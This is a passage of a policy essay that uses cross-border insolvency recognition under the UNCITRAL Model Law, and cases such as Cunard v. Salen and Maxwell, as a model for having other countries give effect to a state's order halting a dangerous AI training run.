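# Cross-border insolvency recognition and automatic stays as a model for halting AI across borders

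## Why a halt order stops at the border, and what insolvency law offers

Cross-border insolvency recognition is a legal procedure through which the courts of one country give effect to a bankruptcy that began in another. A company that fails at home may still own ships, bank accounts or factories abroad. The person in charge of the bankruptcy can ask a court in each country where the company has property to recognise the bankruptcy, and recognition can freeze lawsuits and seizures against the property there. Courts improvised this kind of help for a long time. In 1997 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) offered a standing procedure in its Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency, which states can enact as their own law. The United States did so in 2005, as Chapter 15 of its Bankruptcy Code. A government that wants to stop a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI)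 project can face much the same obstacle as bankruptcy officials did, because the company, its staff and its computers may be in different countries.

### One order, three countries

Suppose a developer headquartered in country A is training a large AI model. Training means running a computation on thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. The developer rents the chips in two data centres, one in country B and one in country C. A's safety authority concludes that the model is dangerous and issues a halt order, which is a binding order by a public authority to stop training, running or copying an AI system. A is the issuing state because its authority made the order. B and C are the receiving states because A asks them to give the order effect.

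Inside A, the authority can fine the company, freeze its accounts and prosecute directors who ignore the order, so far as A's law allows. That may be enough. If the managers live in A and control the passwords, they will often comply, and the machines in B and C will stop without any official there having to act. But the managers may refuse to comply or be unable to. A subsidiary in B may be running the job, the managers may have left the country, or a copy of the weights may already be in C. The owner of the data centre in B has a contract to supply computing power and may owe damages if it cuts off the supply because of a letter from a foreign authority. A's inspectors have no right to enter the building and shut down the machines themselves.

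The classic authority for that last point is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted an officer of the French vessel over France's objection. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that Turkey had broken no rule of international law. But in the passage that Open Casebook reproduces, the judges also said that unless some rule permits it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory. Turkey could try the officer because he was in its custody, but by the same reasoning it could not have sent police to Marseille to arrest him.

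Lawyers therefore separate the power to make rules about conduct abroad from the power to enforce them there. A may well be entitled to forbid its own company to train the model anywhere, but it needs B's consent to enforce the ban inside B. Kamminga (2020) points out that when a state tries to make, apply and enforce rules for events outside its territory, its efforts may conflict with those of the state where they occur, and may breach the ban on interfering in another state's internal affairs.

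B could consent by having its own authority study the evidence and issue a separate halt order under B's law. This would mean deciding the case twice, and it would work only if B's law contains such a power and the authority agrees with A. Alternatively, B's legislature could pass a law in advance that requires B's courts to attach stated consequences to certain kinds of orders from certain kinds of foreign authorities. B would not need to share all of A's rules for this to work. In extradition, for example, police already arrest some suspects for alleged crimes that their own state has no power to legislate about.

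Without a rule for cross-border halt orders, A's lawyers would have to rely on general tools. UNCITRAL (2014) lists those that bankruptcy officials used where no specific law existed. Common-law courts could apply comity, the respect that courts give to foreign laws and decisions without being bound by them. Civil-law courts could issue an exequatur, a local order that makes a foreign decision enforceable. Officials could also use statutes on foreign judgments, and letters rogatory, which are formal requests for help from one court to another. UNCITRAL considers comity and exequatur less predictable than specific legislation, and its reasons also apply to AI. A general statute on judgments may cover only awards of money, or injunctions in disputes between two parties. A court may also decline to treat a foreign bankruptcy order as a "judgment", or may hold that it is not final. An emergency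 halt order would probably face more difficulty on each point, because it awards no money, it comes from a regulator, and an authority that acts in an emergency will usually want to revisit its decision later.

### The creditors' race

A debtor is insolvent when it generally cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. Ordinary debt collection rewards creditors who act quickly, since a creditor who sues and wins can have a bailiff seize the debtor's property. This does little harm while there is enough for everyone, but once there isn't, each creditor has a reason to collect before the others do.

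For example, a company might owe $100 million each to a bank, a supplier and a landlord, all unsecured. It would fetch $180 million if sold as a working business, but only $120 million if sold machine by machine. If the creditors wait and split the proceeds of selling it as a working business, each would receive $60 million. If they race to collect and the company is broken up, the first would collect $100 million, the second the remaining $20 million, and the third nothing. With an equal chance of finishing in each place, a creditor who races can expect $40 million on average, which is $20 million less than each would get by waiting.

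The creditors will still race. A creditor collects the full 100 by racing while the other two wait, and nothing by waiting while they race. Each creditor does better by racing whatever the others do, so together they destroy 60 of value that all of them would have liked to keep.

A 2005 article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* argued that bankruptcy law exists to protect creditors from one another, although the policy debate often assumes that it exists to protect debtors from creditors. The article noted that this idea was already old among legal scholars, who call the difficulty a "common pool" problem. Each creditor of an insolvent company has a reason to collect before the others do, just as each boat at a shared fishing ground has a reason to empty it before the others arrive.

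The remedy is a collective proceeding. One court supervises the debtor's affairs on behalf of all the creditors, and an administrator either sells the assets and distributes the money (liquidation) or tries to make the business viable again (reorganisation). Creditors of the same rank receive the same share of what the debtor owes them. This cannot work if creditors keep seizing assets in the meantime, so the law imposes a stay, a legal bar on starting or continuing specified actions. UNCITRAL's *Legislative Guide on Insolvency Law* (2005) defines the stay broadly to include lawsuits and other individual actions over the debtor's property, the execution of judgments against that property, the termination of contracts with the debtor, and the transfer of assets out of the estate.

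The same company might instead have machines in two countries. Of the $120 million that the machines would fetch separately, $70 million is in country A, where the proceeding is under way, and $50 million is in country B. A's court has imposed a stay, but B's courts do not apply it, so the supplier sues in B and takes the machines there. The business cannot run without them, and the administrator can raise only $70 million from the machines in A. The bank and the landlord still claim $100 million each and the supplier claims its unpaid $50 million. With $250 million in claims, the proceeding pays 28 cents on the dollar. The supplier collects another $14 million, for a total of $64 million. That is only $4 million more than it would have received by waiting, and it costs the bank and the landlord $32 million each.

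A country could try to even things out afterwards. Under the Model Law, for example, a creditor who has received part payment in a foreign insolvency proceeding gets nothing more until other creditors of the same class have received the same proportion of their claims. If A applied such a rule to seizures as well, the supplier would keep its 50 and receive nothing more, while the bank and the landlord would share the 70.

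| What happens ($ million) | Bank | Supplier | Landlord | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free race: bank first, supplier second | 100 | 20 | 0 | 120 |
| Stay holds in A and B, business sold whole | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Stay holds only in A, supplier seizes the machines in B | 28 | 64 | 28 | 120 |
| Same, but the seizure counts against the supplier's share | 35 | 50 | 35 | 120 |

As long as the supplier trusts everyone else to wait, it should wait too, since it would get 60 by waiting and only 50 by seizing the machines now. But if it suspects that the landlord is about to go after the same machines, it will seize them first, because it would get only 35 if the landlord beat it to them. Evening out the creditors' recoveries afterwards reduces this problem, while a stay that also binds in B removes it.

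Even this partial remedy is missing for AI. If B halts the training run and C does not, the developer can move the weights to C and continue training there, and no later payment can undo a finished model or recall a copy. The evasion also comes from the developer itself, whereas in the sums it came from a creditor. Insolvency law does address that danger, and UNCITRAL describes debtors who hide assets or transfer them abroad as a growing problem that the Model Law is partly designed to confront.

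States were slow to close the gap. *The UNCITRAL Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency* (Clift, 2004) reports findings from the 1990s by UNCITRAL and an international association of insolvency practitioners. Many states claimed worldwide effect for their own insolvency orders in their national laws, yet refused to recognise foreign proceedings that claimed the same. Stays were among the measures that could not work effectively across borders. Governments could easily treat halt orders the same way, each insisting that its own should bind everywhere while finding reasons to doubt those of others.

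### Recognition, and what follows from it

Recognition is a decision by the receiving state that a foreign proceeding or order qualifies for legal effect there. In insolvency, the foreign representative must apply for it. This is the person or body authorised in the foreign proceeding to administer the debtor's reorganisation or liquidation, or to represent the proceeding abroad. Under the Model Law, an interim appointee also qualifies, which matters when the appointment is only a few hours old. For a halt order, the natural counterpart would be an official of A's safety authority with written authority to appear before B's court.

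Under the Model Law, recognition "has its own effects rather than importing the consequences of the foreign law", as UNCITRAL explains. When a court in B recognises a proceeding from A, the country where the debtor mainly runs its affairs, B's own statute stops certain actions against the debtor, even if the stay in A is wider, narrower or subject to different conditions. B's legislature has already set these consequences, so B's judge only has to decide whether the foreign proceeding is of the kind that triggers them.

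This kind of stay is called an automatic stay because it takes effect by law after an event, such as a bankruptcy filing or recognition, without a separate decision to grant it. UNCITRAL compares it with a discretionary stay, which a judge decides whether to grant in each case. A discretionary stay can be fitted to the case and spare people who need not be bound, but the court needs time to consider the issues, and nobody can be sure beforehand whom the stay will bind. An automatic stay is quicker and more predictable, and the law can still let an affected party ask for relief from it.

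A cross-border stay is only partly automatic. It may follow from recognition without further argument, but a court must first grant recognition, and the debtor's position can change a good deal while the court considers the application. In its guidance for judges, UNCITRAL (2022) describes insolvency proceedings as inherently chaotic and warns that value "evaporates quickly". Between the application and the decision, the court can grant temporary protection, called provisional relief.

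### How far the likeness goes

Insolvency stays and AI halt orders are most alike in that both can use a rule agreed in advance, under which country B's own law sets out what happens there when a qualifying order arrives from country A. The comparison is most doubtful on who bears the burden, because an insolvency stay mostly protects the company, while a halt order restrains it.

According to INSOL Europe's guidance on the European Union's restructuring rules, a stay lets the debtor keep operating, or at least preserve the value of its estate, while it negotiates with creditors. The acts that UNCITRAL lists for a stay to cover include interrupting essential supplies to the debtor, such as electricity. A court may therefore forbid a power company to cut off an insolvent factory, whereas a halt order for a data centre might require the company to cut off its power.

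Insolvency law also lets safety regulators act despite the stay. UNCITRAL suggests exceptions for actions that restrain environmental damage or activities harmful to public health and safety. The US Bankruptcy Code excepts a government's enforcement of its police and regulatory power, as DailyDAC notes, so a bankrupt AI developer there could not count on the automatic stay to hold off a safety regulator. Under the existing scheme, a domestic halt order therefore looks more like an exception to the stay than an example of one.

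A ban on moving model weights out of B would resemble one effect of recognising a main proceeding under the Model Law, which also suspends the debtor's right to transfer or otherwise dispose of its assets. But the incentives differ. In the calculation above, the bank and the landlord gain from a stay that binds in B, so they have good reason to support the request for one. A data centre in B that loses its largest customer to a foreign halt order gains nothing financially and will probably oppose recognition.

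Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for applying the insolvency design to AI halts, so the case for it has to rest on how the design has performed in insolvency. The two most important questions are how quickly recognition works in practice, from the application to the moment when people in the receiving state must stop, and whether a procedure that states built to keep failing companies in one piece could give effect to an order that shuts down part of a healthy one.

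## Before 1997: courts helped foreign bankruptcies case by case

Before 1997, many countries gave a foreign liquidator seeking a failed company's assets no right to appear in court, or demanded elaborate diplomatic steps first, according to *Transnational Insolvency* (US National Bankruptcy Review Commission, 1997). Countries mostly followed what the Commission called the "grab rule", under which each took the assets inside its borders and divided them according to its own procedures and priorities. The Commission complained that shrewd debtors used modern technology to move assets quickly between countries, while cumbersome recognition procedures delayed the officials who tried to follow.

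### What a US judge weighed under section 304

The United States did more than most countries to help foreign bankruptcies. In 1978 Congress enacted section 304 of the Bankruptcy Code, which let a foreign representative open an "ancillary" case, a limited case in support of the foreign bankruptcy, without starting a second full bankruptcy. The judge could forbid lawsuits against the debtor, block the enforcement of judgments against its property, or transfer its US assets to the foreign proceeding. Congress deliberately left out any reciprocity requirement, so the representative did not have to prove that courts in the representative's own country would do the same for an American.

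Filing the case did not freeze anything, however. As *Extending Extraterritorial Accommodations in Foreign Insolvency* points out, a section 304 case brought no automatic stay, and creditors could go on seizing assets until a judge told them to stop. The judge first had to decide what would best assure an economical and speedy administration of the debtor's estate, in light of six factors:

1. just treatment of everyone with a claim on the estate
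2. protection of US creditors against prejudice and inconvenience in pursuing their claims abroad
3. prevention of preferential or fraudulent transfers of the debtor's property
4. distribution of the proceeds substantially in the order that US law prescribes
5. comity
6. a fresh start for the debtor, if the debtor was an individual

Congress did not say how much weight each factor should carry. A House committee wanted to give judges "the maximum flexibility", but this also made their decisions hard to predict, because comity and the US order of distribution can conflict. Mexico, for example, pays a bankrupt company's employees first, while the United States ranks them much lower, as Bortner notes in *Mind the Gap*. Suppose a Mexican company fails with $10 million in a New York account and nothing else. It owes $8 million in wages in Mexico and $10 million to an American supplier. If the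 judge follows comity and sends the money to Mexico, the employees take $8 million and the supplier gets $2 million. If the judge protects the US creditor by keeping the money in New York and applying US priorities, the supplier could get a good deal more.

Judges differed in how readily they helped. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Ionica PLC Comity Taken Seriously* describes a case in which the bankruptcy court went through the factors and relied mainly on comity. But Guzman (2000) wrote in *International Bankruptcy* that US courts were often reluctant to hand over assets when doing so would hurt local creditors. Guzman supported giving control to the debtor's home court, so he had no motive to exaggerate this reluctance. The Commission called the overall US record "enviable" but acknowledged that some courts had been more internationally minded than others.

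### Cunard v. Salen

A foreign debtor could also skip section 304 and ask an ordinary court for help on the basis of comity alone. The leading example is *Cunard Steamship Company Limited v. Salen Reefer Services AB* (1985), in which Judge Edward Re wrote the appeal court's opinion. Salen, a Swedish company, began bankruptcy proceedings in Stockholm on 19 December 1984, and Swedish law suspended its creditors' lawsuits. Three weeks later the British shipping company Cunard persuaded a federal court in New York to attach (freeze) assets that another company held there for Salen. Cunard wanted security for a claim it planned to arbitrate in London.

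Salen asked the New York court on 24 January to release the assets. The court did so on 1 May, and the decision was upheld on appeal on 19 September. The appeal court considered section 304 the better route but found no sign that Congress had meant it to be the only one.

Cunard argued that the Stockholm court had no jurisdiction over it. Re agreed that a foreign court needs jurisdiction over a defendant before American courts will enforce its money judgment against that defendant. But he held that a bankruptcy court needs jurisdiction only over the bankrupt, because its purpose is to distribute the assets in an orderly way, and no court had required it to have jurisdiction over every creditor. An AI halt order would need a similar rule, since an order from country A would be of little use in country B unless it bound data centre owners over whom country A has no power.

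Cunard also objected that a Swedish court might not do the same for an American bankruptcy. Both sides seemed to accept that no Swedish court had faced the question. The American court held that reciprocity could be relevant but that Salen did not have to prove it.

This was an easy case in one respect, since no American creditor stood to lose. Cunard was an English company, and its contract with Salen had no connection with the United States. The district court had said it would not grant comity if doing so would prejudice US citizens, so a New York creditor might well have kept the assets.

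Cunard's attachment lasted 112 days before the court lifted it. Salen could wait because the attachment kept the assets in place. A training run would have continued throughout that time unless the court had ordered an interim halt.

The ruling did not settle the next dispute. In *Victrix SS Co., SA v. Salen Dry Cargo AB* (1986), a creditor of another Salen company had already won a judgment in England. The New York court had to choose which of two foreign proceedings deserved comity, which it called an "unprecedented position". It chose the Swedish bankruptcy, but a lawyer advising either side could not have been sure of that beforehand.

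### The Maxwell protocol

In November 1991 the British publisher Robert Maxwell died, and his business empire soon collapsed. Maxwell Communication Corporation was managed from London and had borrowed mostly in England, but about 80 percent of its assets were in the United States. Its managers filed for bankruptcy in New York on 16 December and in London the next day. According to Davis Polk's *Comity and drama*, they filed in New York because they wanted to stay in control, and then in London because they feared personal liability under British law.

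Two courts now had full proceedings over the same company, and neither was assisting the other. Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company can remain in charge of its own reorganisation, whereas the London judge, Leonard Hoffmann, appointed accountants from Price Waterhouse as administrators to run the company. Judge Cardamone (1996), in *Maxwell Communication Corp. ex rel. Homan v. Societe Generale*, recounts how the courts avoided conflict. Tina Brozman, the bankruptcy judge in New York, appointed an examiner, Richard Gitlin, and instructed him to mediate and to harmonise the two cases. Gitlin and the administrators then agreed in writing how to coordinate their work, and both judges authorised the agreement, known as the Protocol. Brozman accepted the administrators as the company's management in the US case, and Hoffmann allowed Gitlin to appear before the High Court.

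The arrangement worked well. The administrators pooled all the company's assets, sold businesses as going concerns, and let creditors file claims in either country. They drew up an American reorganisation plan and an English scheme that depended on each other. Brozman approved the plan on 14 July 1993, and Hoffmann approved the scheme a week later, 19 months after the filings.

But the plan and the scheme did not settle whether the company could recover money paid to certain banks just before it failed. On 26 November 1991, under pressure from Barclays, Maxwell had repaid a $30 million overdraft. US law lets a bankrupt company recover many payments made to creditors in the 90 days before filing. English law also requires the company to have meant to put the creditor in a better position. The administrators would have struggled to prove that, so they wanted to sue in New York. In July 1992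 Barclays obtained an order from a different High Court judge forbidding the suit, but Hoffmann lifted it after a hearing. Three levels of US courts then rejected the administrators' claims, the last in August 1996, nearly five years after the payment. The appeal court reasoned that comity required it to defer to English law.

Maxwell became the model for many later protocols, and Clift quotes a commentator who called such case-by-case cooperation the "de facto norm". This cooperation depended heavily on the people involved. Brozman and Hoffmann both wanted to cooperate and had the legal freedom to do so. Clift explains that judges in some countries could act only under specific powers and hesitated to rely on implied ones. The Commission found that many countries gave their officials no authority to cooperate, even if they wanted to. Maxwell also involved only two courts, while *International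 Insolvency* recounts that the bank BCCI, which failed in the same period, had establishments in some seventy-five countries.

The creditors also had reason to support the Protocol. A data centre owner facing a halt order would have no reason to support a similar agreement, and safety officials might not have time to negotiate one.

### Universalism and territorialism

Scholars disagreed about whether Maxwell previewed what courts would generally do or was a lucky exception. Jay Westbrook is the best-known advocate of universalism, which he defines in *A Global Solution to Multinational Default* (2000) as the administration of an international insolvency by "a leading court applying a single bankruptcy law". He considers it the correct long-term solution. He argues that a collective proceeding has to cover the whole market in which the debtor operates, because only then can one court gather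 all the assets and share out their value fairly.

Westbrook accepts that countries will not agree on a single bankruptcy law for some time. Until they do, he supports modified universalism, which *Global Insolvency Proceedings for a Global Market* (Westbrook, 2018) describes as universalism adapted to a world of nation-states with differing laws. A central court, normally in the debtor's home country, coordinates the case. Courts elsewhere may open their own proceedings, but they try to get as close as they can to the result of a single worldwide proceeding. On this view, judges who have a suitable legal framework will increasingly defer to the central court. By 2018 Westbrook thought countries had largely abandoned the grab rule.

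In *The Case for Cooperative Territoriality in International Bankruptcy*, LoPucki (2000) argues for a system in which each country handles the assets on its own territory and cooperates with others to some degree. LoPucki objects that universalism can work only if countries have essentially uniform laws on bankruptcy and on which creditors get paid first, which they do not. It is also impossible to pin down where a multinational company is really located, so a company could choose its "home", and with it the rights of its creditors, and other countries would have to accept the consequences. LoPucki thinks governments are right to fear this.

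LoPucki also expected the modified version to disappoint, predicting in 1999 that it "will often, if not usually, lead to a refusal to cooperate" (quoted in Dawson, 2015, *The Problem of Local Methods in Cross Border Insolvencies*). According to *On the Road to Universalism* (Mevorach, 2011), territorialists expected judges to profess universalism but use whatever discretion the law gave them to protect local creditors. In the example of the Mexican company, Westbrook would expect New York judges to become more willing to send the money to Mexico, while LoPucki would expect them to keep enough of it to protect the American supplier. Later court records make it possible to test these predictions.

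LoPucki's worry about companies choosing their home country also applies to AI developers. A bankrupt company might look for a country whose laws favour it over its creditors, whereas an AI developer would look for one whose government is unlikely to issue halt orders at all. Other countries would then have no order to recognise.

Westbrook also concedes that recognition takes time, and suggests a partial remedy. A court can forbid anyone under its jurisdiction to act against the debtor anywhere in the world. For instance, a bankruptcy court in Manhattan can bind JPMorgan Chase everywhere because the bank does business in Manhattan. Westbrook calls this an indirect global stay, and it works best in "control countries", such as the United States and the United Kingdom, where many of the large creditors are present. For a halt order, the equivalent of a control country would be one with power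 over the main chip suppliers and cloud companies. It could order them to stop serving the developer abroad before any foreign court had ruled, though it could not bind a data centre owner with no presence there.

### Why a model law and not a treaty

Governments had tried several times to replace this improvisation with treaties. Some regional treaties succeeded, including one among the Nordic countries in 1933, but Clift notes that they generally suit countries whose insolvency and commercial laws are already similar. Only Cyprus ratified the Council of Europe's Istanbul Convention of 1990. The European Union's own convention had been stalled for two decades before the member states agreed on a text in 1995. The Commission expected final approval in 1997, but the convention never came into force, and the EU eventually turned the text into a regulation that took effect in 2002. Clift writes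 that such treaties take great effort to negotiate, and she quotes one commentator who thought that the more useful a treaty would be in practice, the harder it was to conclude.

In the 1980s a committee of practising lawyers at the International Bar Association wrote a model statute that any legislature could adopt. *A Model for International Bankruptcy* (2005) records that it was "largely ignored". Clift concludes from the attempt that the idea of a model law was workable, but that governments had to help write the text if they were later to enact it.

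UNCITRAL followed both. At its 1992 congress, one speaker argued that harmonising bankruptcy laws themselves was impractical, but that UNCITRAL could reduce the international part of the problem to a manageable size. Between 1993 and 1995, UNCITRAL held meetings with INSOL International, an association of insolvency practitioners, and brought in judges from many countries. Formal negotiations opened in Vienna in October 1995. About forty countries took part and decided everything by consensus.

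A significant minority wanted a treaty, partly because it could guarantee reciprocity. The majority, with the United States prominent among them, preferred a model law as a first step because more countries could adopt it, and sooner. The Commission thought reciprocity requirements usually cut the chances of cooperation in international litigation to "somewhere near zero". Under such requirements, each country can refuse to help until it has proof that the other will.

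UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law in May 1997, about a year and a half after negotiations began. A country can enact it without waiting for others to ratify anything, and can adjust the wording to fit its own legal system. As a result, the text may differ between countries, and a country that enacts it gains no right to the same treatment elsewhere. Two or three governments could start giving effect to each other's AI halt orders on the same basis, but each would have to accept that another could repeal or narrow its law before the first emergency.

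## 1997: what the UNCITRAL Model Law requires of a court

Section 304 had given American judges six factors to weigh. Under the Model Law, a judge must recognise a foreign bankruptcy if the application meets a short list of conditions. If the bankruptcy is in the debtor's home country, recognition automatically triggers a stay.

The example company, with machines in countries A and B, has its registered office and managers in A. On Monday a court in A opens an insolvency proceeding and appoints an administrator. The supplier has already won a judgment in B, and bailiffs plan to collect the machines there on Friday. B has enacted the Model Law word for word.

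### The application

Under Article 9, the administrator, as foreign representative, can apply directly to B's court without a licence or help from A's consulate. Under Article 10, the application alone does not give the court power over the representative or the debtor's foreign assets for any purpose beyond the application itself. This rule addresses a concern among representatives and creditors that a single request for help might give the court power over the debtor's property everywhere.

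Under Article 15, the administrator must submit a certified copy of the decision that opened the proceeding and appointed him, or a certificate from A's court confirming both. If neither is available, B's court can accept other evidence. The administrator must also disclose every other foreign proceeding he knows of that concerns the debtor, so that the judge in B does not grant relief that conflicts with a case in C. The court may ask for translations, and UNCITRAL advises states not to add requirements of their own.

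Article 16 spares the judge most of the inquiry these papers might otherwise require. The judge may presume that the papers are genuine even if they have not been legalised. Courts have often insisted on legalisation, in which a diplomat or consul certifies the signature and seal on a foreign document, in some countries after several other offices have handled it. The judge may also presume that the proceeding and the administrator fit the Model Law's definitions if A's decision indicates that they do. Unless someone proves otherwise, the judge presumes that the company's registered office is the centre of its main interests.

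The judge can still call for more evidence if something looks wrong. To reduce the need for it, UNCITRAL suggests that a court handling an international case state in its order the facts a foreign judge will look for. An authority drafting a halt order could do the same with little extra work, by naming the statute it acted under, the developer's head office and the official entitled to appear abroad.

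### What qualifies as a foreign proceeding

Under Article 17, B's court must recognise the proceeding if it fits the definition of a foreign proceeding, the applicant fits the definition of a foreign representative, the papers are in order and the application has gone to the right court. The judge can otherwise refuse only under the public-policy exception.

Most of the legal difficulty is in the definition of a foreign proceeding, which has several parts:

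- The proceeding must be collective, so it has to deal with substantially all of the debtor's assets and debts. One creditor's attempt to collect does not count.
- It must rest on a law relating to insolvency, although the statute may have another name, such as a companies act.
- A foreign court must control or supervise both the debtor's assets and its affairs.
- The purpose must be to reorganise or liquidate the debtor.

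Interim proceedings count if they have all these features. UNCITRAL wanted to include them because in many countries insolvency cases run for weeks or months before a court confirms them.

The Model Law defines a "foreign court" as any "judicial or other authority competent to control or supervise" the proceeding, so a case run by an administrative body gets the same treatment as one run by a judge. For example, a regulator's receivership of a brokerage firm can qualify, provided it is collective. B can also assign recognition to an authority other than a court.

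A safety authority's halt order would not meet the definition, although coming from a regulator would not by itself disqualify it. The order does not deal with the developer's debts, the developer may be solvent, and the purpose is to stop an activity. UNCITRAL also doubts that a proceeding qualifies when its representative can only preserve assets, which is probably the closest thing in insolvency practice to a pure freeze. Countries that wanted to recognise halt orders would need a new statute with its own definition, even if they copied the rest of the Model Law.

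The definition describes what a proceeding does and avoids national labels, and judges have to interpret it without relying on such labels either. UNCITRAL's guidance for judges gives the example of *Rubin v Eurofinance*, in which American receivers asked an English court to recognise the bankruptcy of a business trust. American law treats such a trust as a legal entity, but English law does not, so an opponent argued that there was no "debtor". The judge answered that a "parochial interpretation" of the word would be "perverse", given the Model Law's international origin.

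The 1997 text deals with one debtor at a time, which leaves a gap when a subsidiary owns the assets. UNCITRAL later wrote a separate model law for corporate groups and another for judgments connected with an insolvency. Atkins and Bretag (2026) count both among the partial solutions to the Model Law's current problems, along with a draft on which country's law should apply.

Article 1 lets a country exclude certain kinds of debtor, such as banks and insurance companies. Many countries handle these firms' failures under a special regime because they threaten many people and usually require especially prompt and careful action, for instance to prevent a run on deposits. This should worry anyone who hopes to borrow the design for AI emergencies, because governments were most likely to exempt the cases where delay was most dangerous and many outsiders could be hurt. UNCITRAL does advise against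 excluding such firms entirely, since a foreign bank may have assets in B that B's own banking rules do not reach.

### Main, non-main or neither

The court must next decide how closely the debtor is connected with the country where the proceeding is taking place. A foreign main proceeding is one in the country of the debtor's centre of main interests, or COMI. The Model Law does not define COMI beyond the presumption about the registered office. Under UNCITRAL's guide, revised in 2013, judges should look mainly at where the company's central administration takes place and whether creditors could readily tell that it was there. The second factor is included because lenders want to know in advance which country's bankruptcy law they may face.

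If these two factors leave the answer unclear, the judge can consider others, such as the location of the main assets, the employees, the books or the regulator that supervised the company. Whoever disputes the presumption has to produce the evidence. The judge determines COMI as of the day the foreign proceeding began, because by the time of the application the business may have closed, leaving only the liquidator. If the company moved shortly before that day, UNCITRAL advises the judge to examine the factors more carefully. Disputes over COMI became a large part of later practice.

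A foreign non-main proceeding is one in a country where the debtor has only an establishment, meaning a place where it runs a "non-transitory" business using staff and goods or services. The court does not presume that an establishment exists. A bank account or a warehouse full of goods would not normally be enough on its own.

| Debtor's link with the country of the proceeding | Recognition | Automatic stay | Discretionary relief after recognition |
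|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of main interests | As a main proceeding | Yes | Yes |
| Establishment only | As a non-main proceeding | No | Yes, but limited to matters that belong in that proceeding |
| Assets only | None | No | None under the Model Law |

The drafters chose a single test for a main proceeding. UNCITRAL advises against alternative tests because two countries might then both claim to have one. Governments writing a rule for halt orders would face the same choice, and copying insolvency's categories unchanged would give odd results. Suppose the developer only rents chips in C and has no staff there. The developer probably has no establishment in C, so B would not recognise C's halt order, even though the training run is taking place in C. C could switch off the chips on its own territory, but it would have no right to ask B to stop a copy.

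### A check of form, with no second trial

In the example, B's judge must be satisfied that A's proceeding is of the right kind and that the company has its COMI in A. The judge does not consider whether A's court was right to open the proceeding under A's law. A creditor who thinks it was wrong has to challenge the decision in A. B's court may rely on A's findings but is not strictly bound by them, and it must satisfy itself that the definitions are met. UNCITRAL would prefer appeals in B to be similarly limited to whether the lower court observed the requirements for recognition.

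This is one of the two design choices that matter most for halt orders. A court in B that applied the same approach to AI would check whether the order came from an authority on an agreed list, whether the developer had the required link with A, and whether the order was still in force. Because it would not ask whether the model was dangerous, the court could avoid weeks of expert evidence, and A would not have to show it secret test results. But this is a lot to ask of B, which would be shutting down a business on its own territory based on a judgment that nobody in B had examined. It is easier to accept in insolvency, because bankruptcies are familiar everywhere and the foreign court usually has little reason to open one for a healthy company.

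The Model Law requires the court to decide "at the earliest possible time" but sets no deadline. UNCITRAL concedes that the phrase has "a degree of elasticity". A simple case might take days, and a contested one might take months. National rules on notice account for some of the difference. In some countries, constitutional principles may require the court to hear the affected parties first. Others let the court decide without notifying them, in case the debtor uses the warning to hide assets. The Model Law does not change these rules. UNCITRAL's guidance for judges adds that judges need time to read the papers and that everyone with an interest should normally get a hearing.

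### Before the decision

The supplier's bailiffs are due on Friday, and B's court may not have ruled on recognition by then. If the administrator applies on Tuesday, he can ask for provisional relief under Article 19 the same day. The judge may grant it if it is "urgently needed" to protect the debtor's assets or the interests of the creditors.

The court can stay execution against the machines, which would stop the bailiffs. It can also suspend the company's right to transfer its property, order witnesses to give evidence, or entrust assets that are perishable or otherwise at risk to the administrator or someone else. A further clause allows any other relief that B's law makes available to its own administrators. The stay that Article 19 mentions is narrower than the one that follows recognition because it covers only execution and lets ordinary lawsuits continue.

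The judge can grant this protection only after the administrator has applied for recognition, and does not have to grant any of it. The protection ends when the court decides on recognition, though the judge can extend it to avoid a gap. UNCITRAL advises states not to restrict unnecessarily which courts can hear these urgent requests.

So the automatic stay does not apply in the week that matters most to the supplier and the administrator. The machines are protected on Friday only if a judge has read the application and agreed that it is urgent. A halt order under the same design would depend even more on provisional relief, because a developer that wanted to evade it would not wait for the recognition hearing.

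### What recognition sets off

Suppose B's court recognises A's case as a main proceeding three weeks later. Under Article 20, creditors can no longer start or continue individual lawsuits over the company's assets or debts, nobody can execute a judgment against its assets, and the company loses the right to sell, mortgage or otherwise dispose of them. In countries where these effects require a court order, UNCITRAL wants the statute to oblige the judge to issue one.

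The stay also covers arbitration, but it may be hard to enforce if the arbitrators sit in a third country. The Model Law leaves penalties to each country. UNCITRAL thinks that undoing a forbidden transfer serves creditors better than punishing the debtor, because the aim is to recover the property. For model weights, that preference would have to be reversed. A court can void the sale of a machine and get the machine back, but it can never be sure that it has retrieved every copy of a file, so it would have to rely more on the threat of punishment.

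The other important design choice is that these effects come from B's law. Suppose the bank has a mortgage on the machines in B. A's law makes secured lenders wait during a bankruptcy, but B's law exempts them from the stay. After recognition, the bank can still seize the machines in B unless the judge grants further relief. If the laws were reversed, the bank would have to wait in B even though it would have been free to act in A. UNCITRAL considers this justified because these effects are needed for an orderly cross-border case, whatever the home country's law provides. National laws typically make exceptions for secured creditors, the debtor's ordinary business payments and unfinished trades on financial markets.

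The same approach would let countries with different AI laws work together. Country A might order a developer to delete a model, while country B's statute only required the data centre to stop running it and keep the files sealed. B could recognise A's order and apply its own milder measure. B's legislature would know in advance the most that a foreign order could do on its territory, and data centre owners there would have to study only one country's rules. However, A could not be sure of getting everything it ordered.

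B also keeps the power to run a local insolvency proceeding if the company has assets there, even after recognizing the foreign one. If a local proceeding was already under way when the administrator applied, the automatic stay never takes effect, and any other relief must be consistent with the local case. If the local proceeding starts later, the court must modify or end the stay where the two conflict. The local proceeding generally covers only the assets in B, but it takes priority for those assets. Governments would probably want a similar power in any AI version, so that B's own safety authority could open an investigation and replace A's order with its own decision. This would reassure B, but a developer with friends in B's government could lobby for B to use the power.

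Article 21 lets the court add to the automatic effects, or grant similar relief for a non-main proceeding, where this is necessary to protect the assets or the creditors. The judge can order people to hand over information, put the administrator in charge of the machines in B, or let him distribute the proceeds. The judge can allow the distribution only if satisfied that creditors in B are adequately protected. For a non-main proceeding, the relief must concern assets that should be administered in that proceeding under B's law, or information required for it.

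### Safeguards and the public-policy exception

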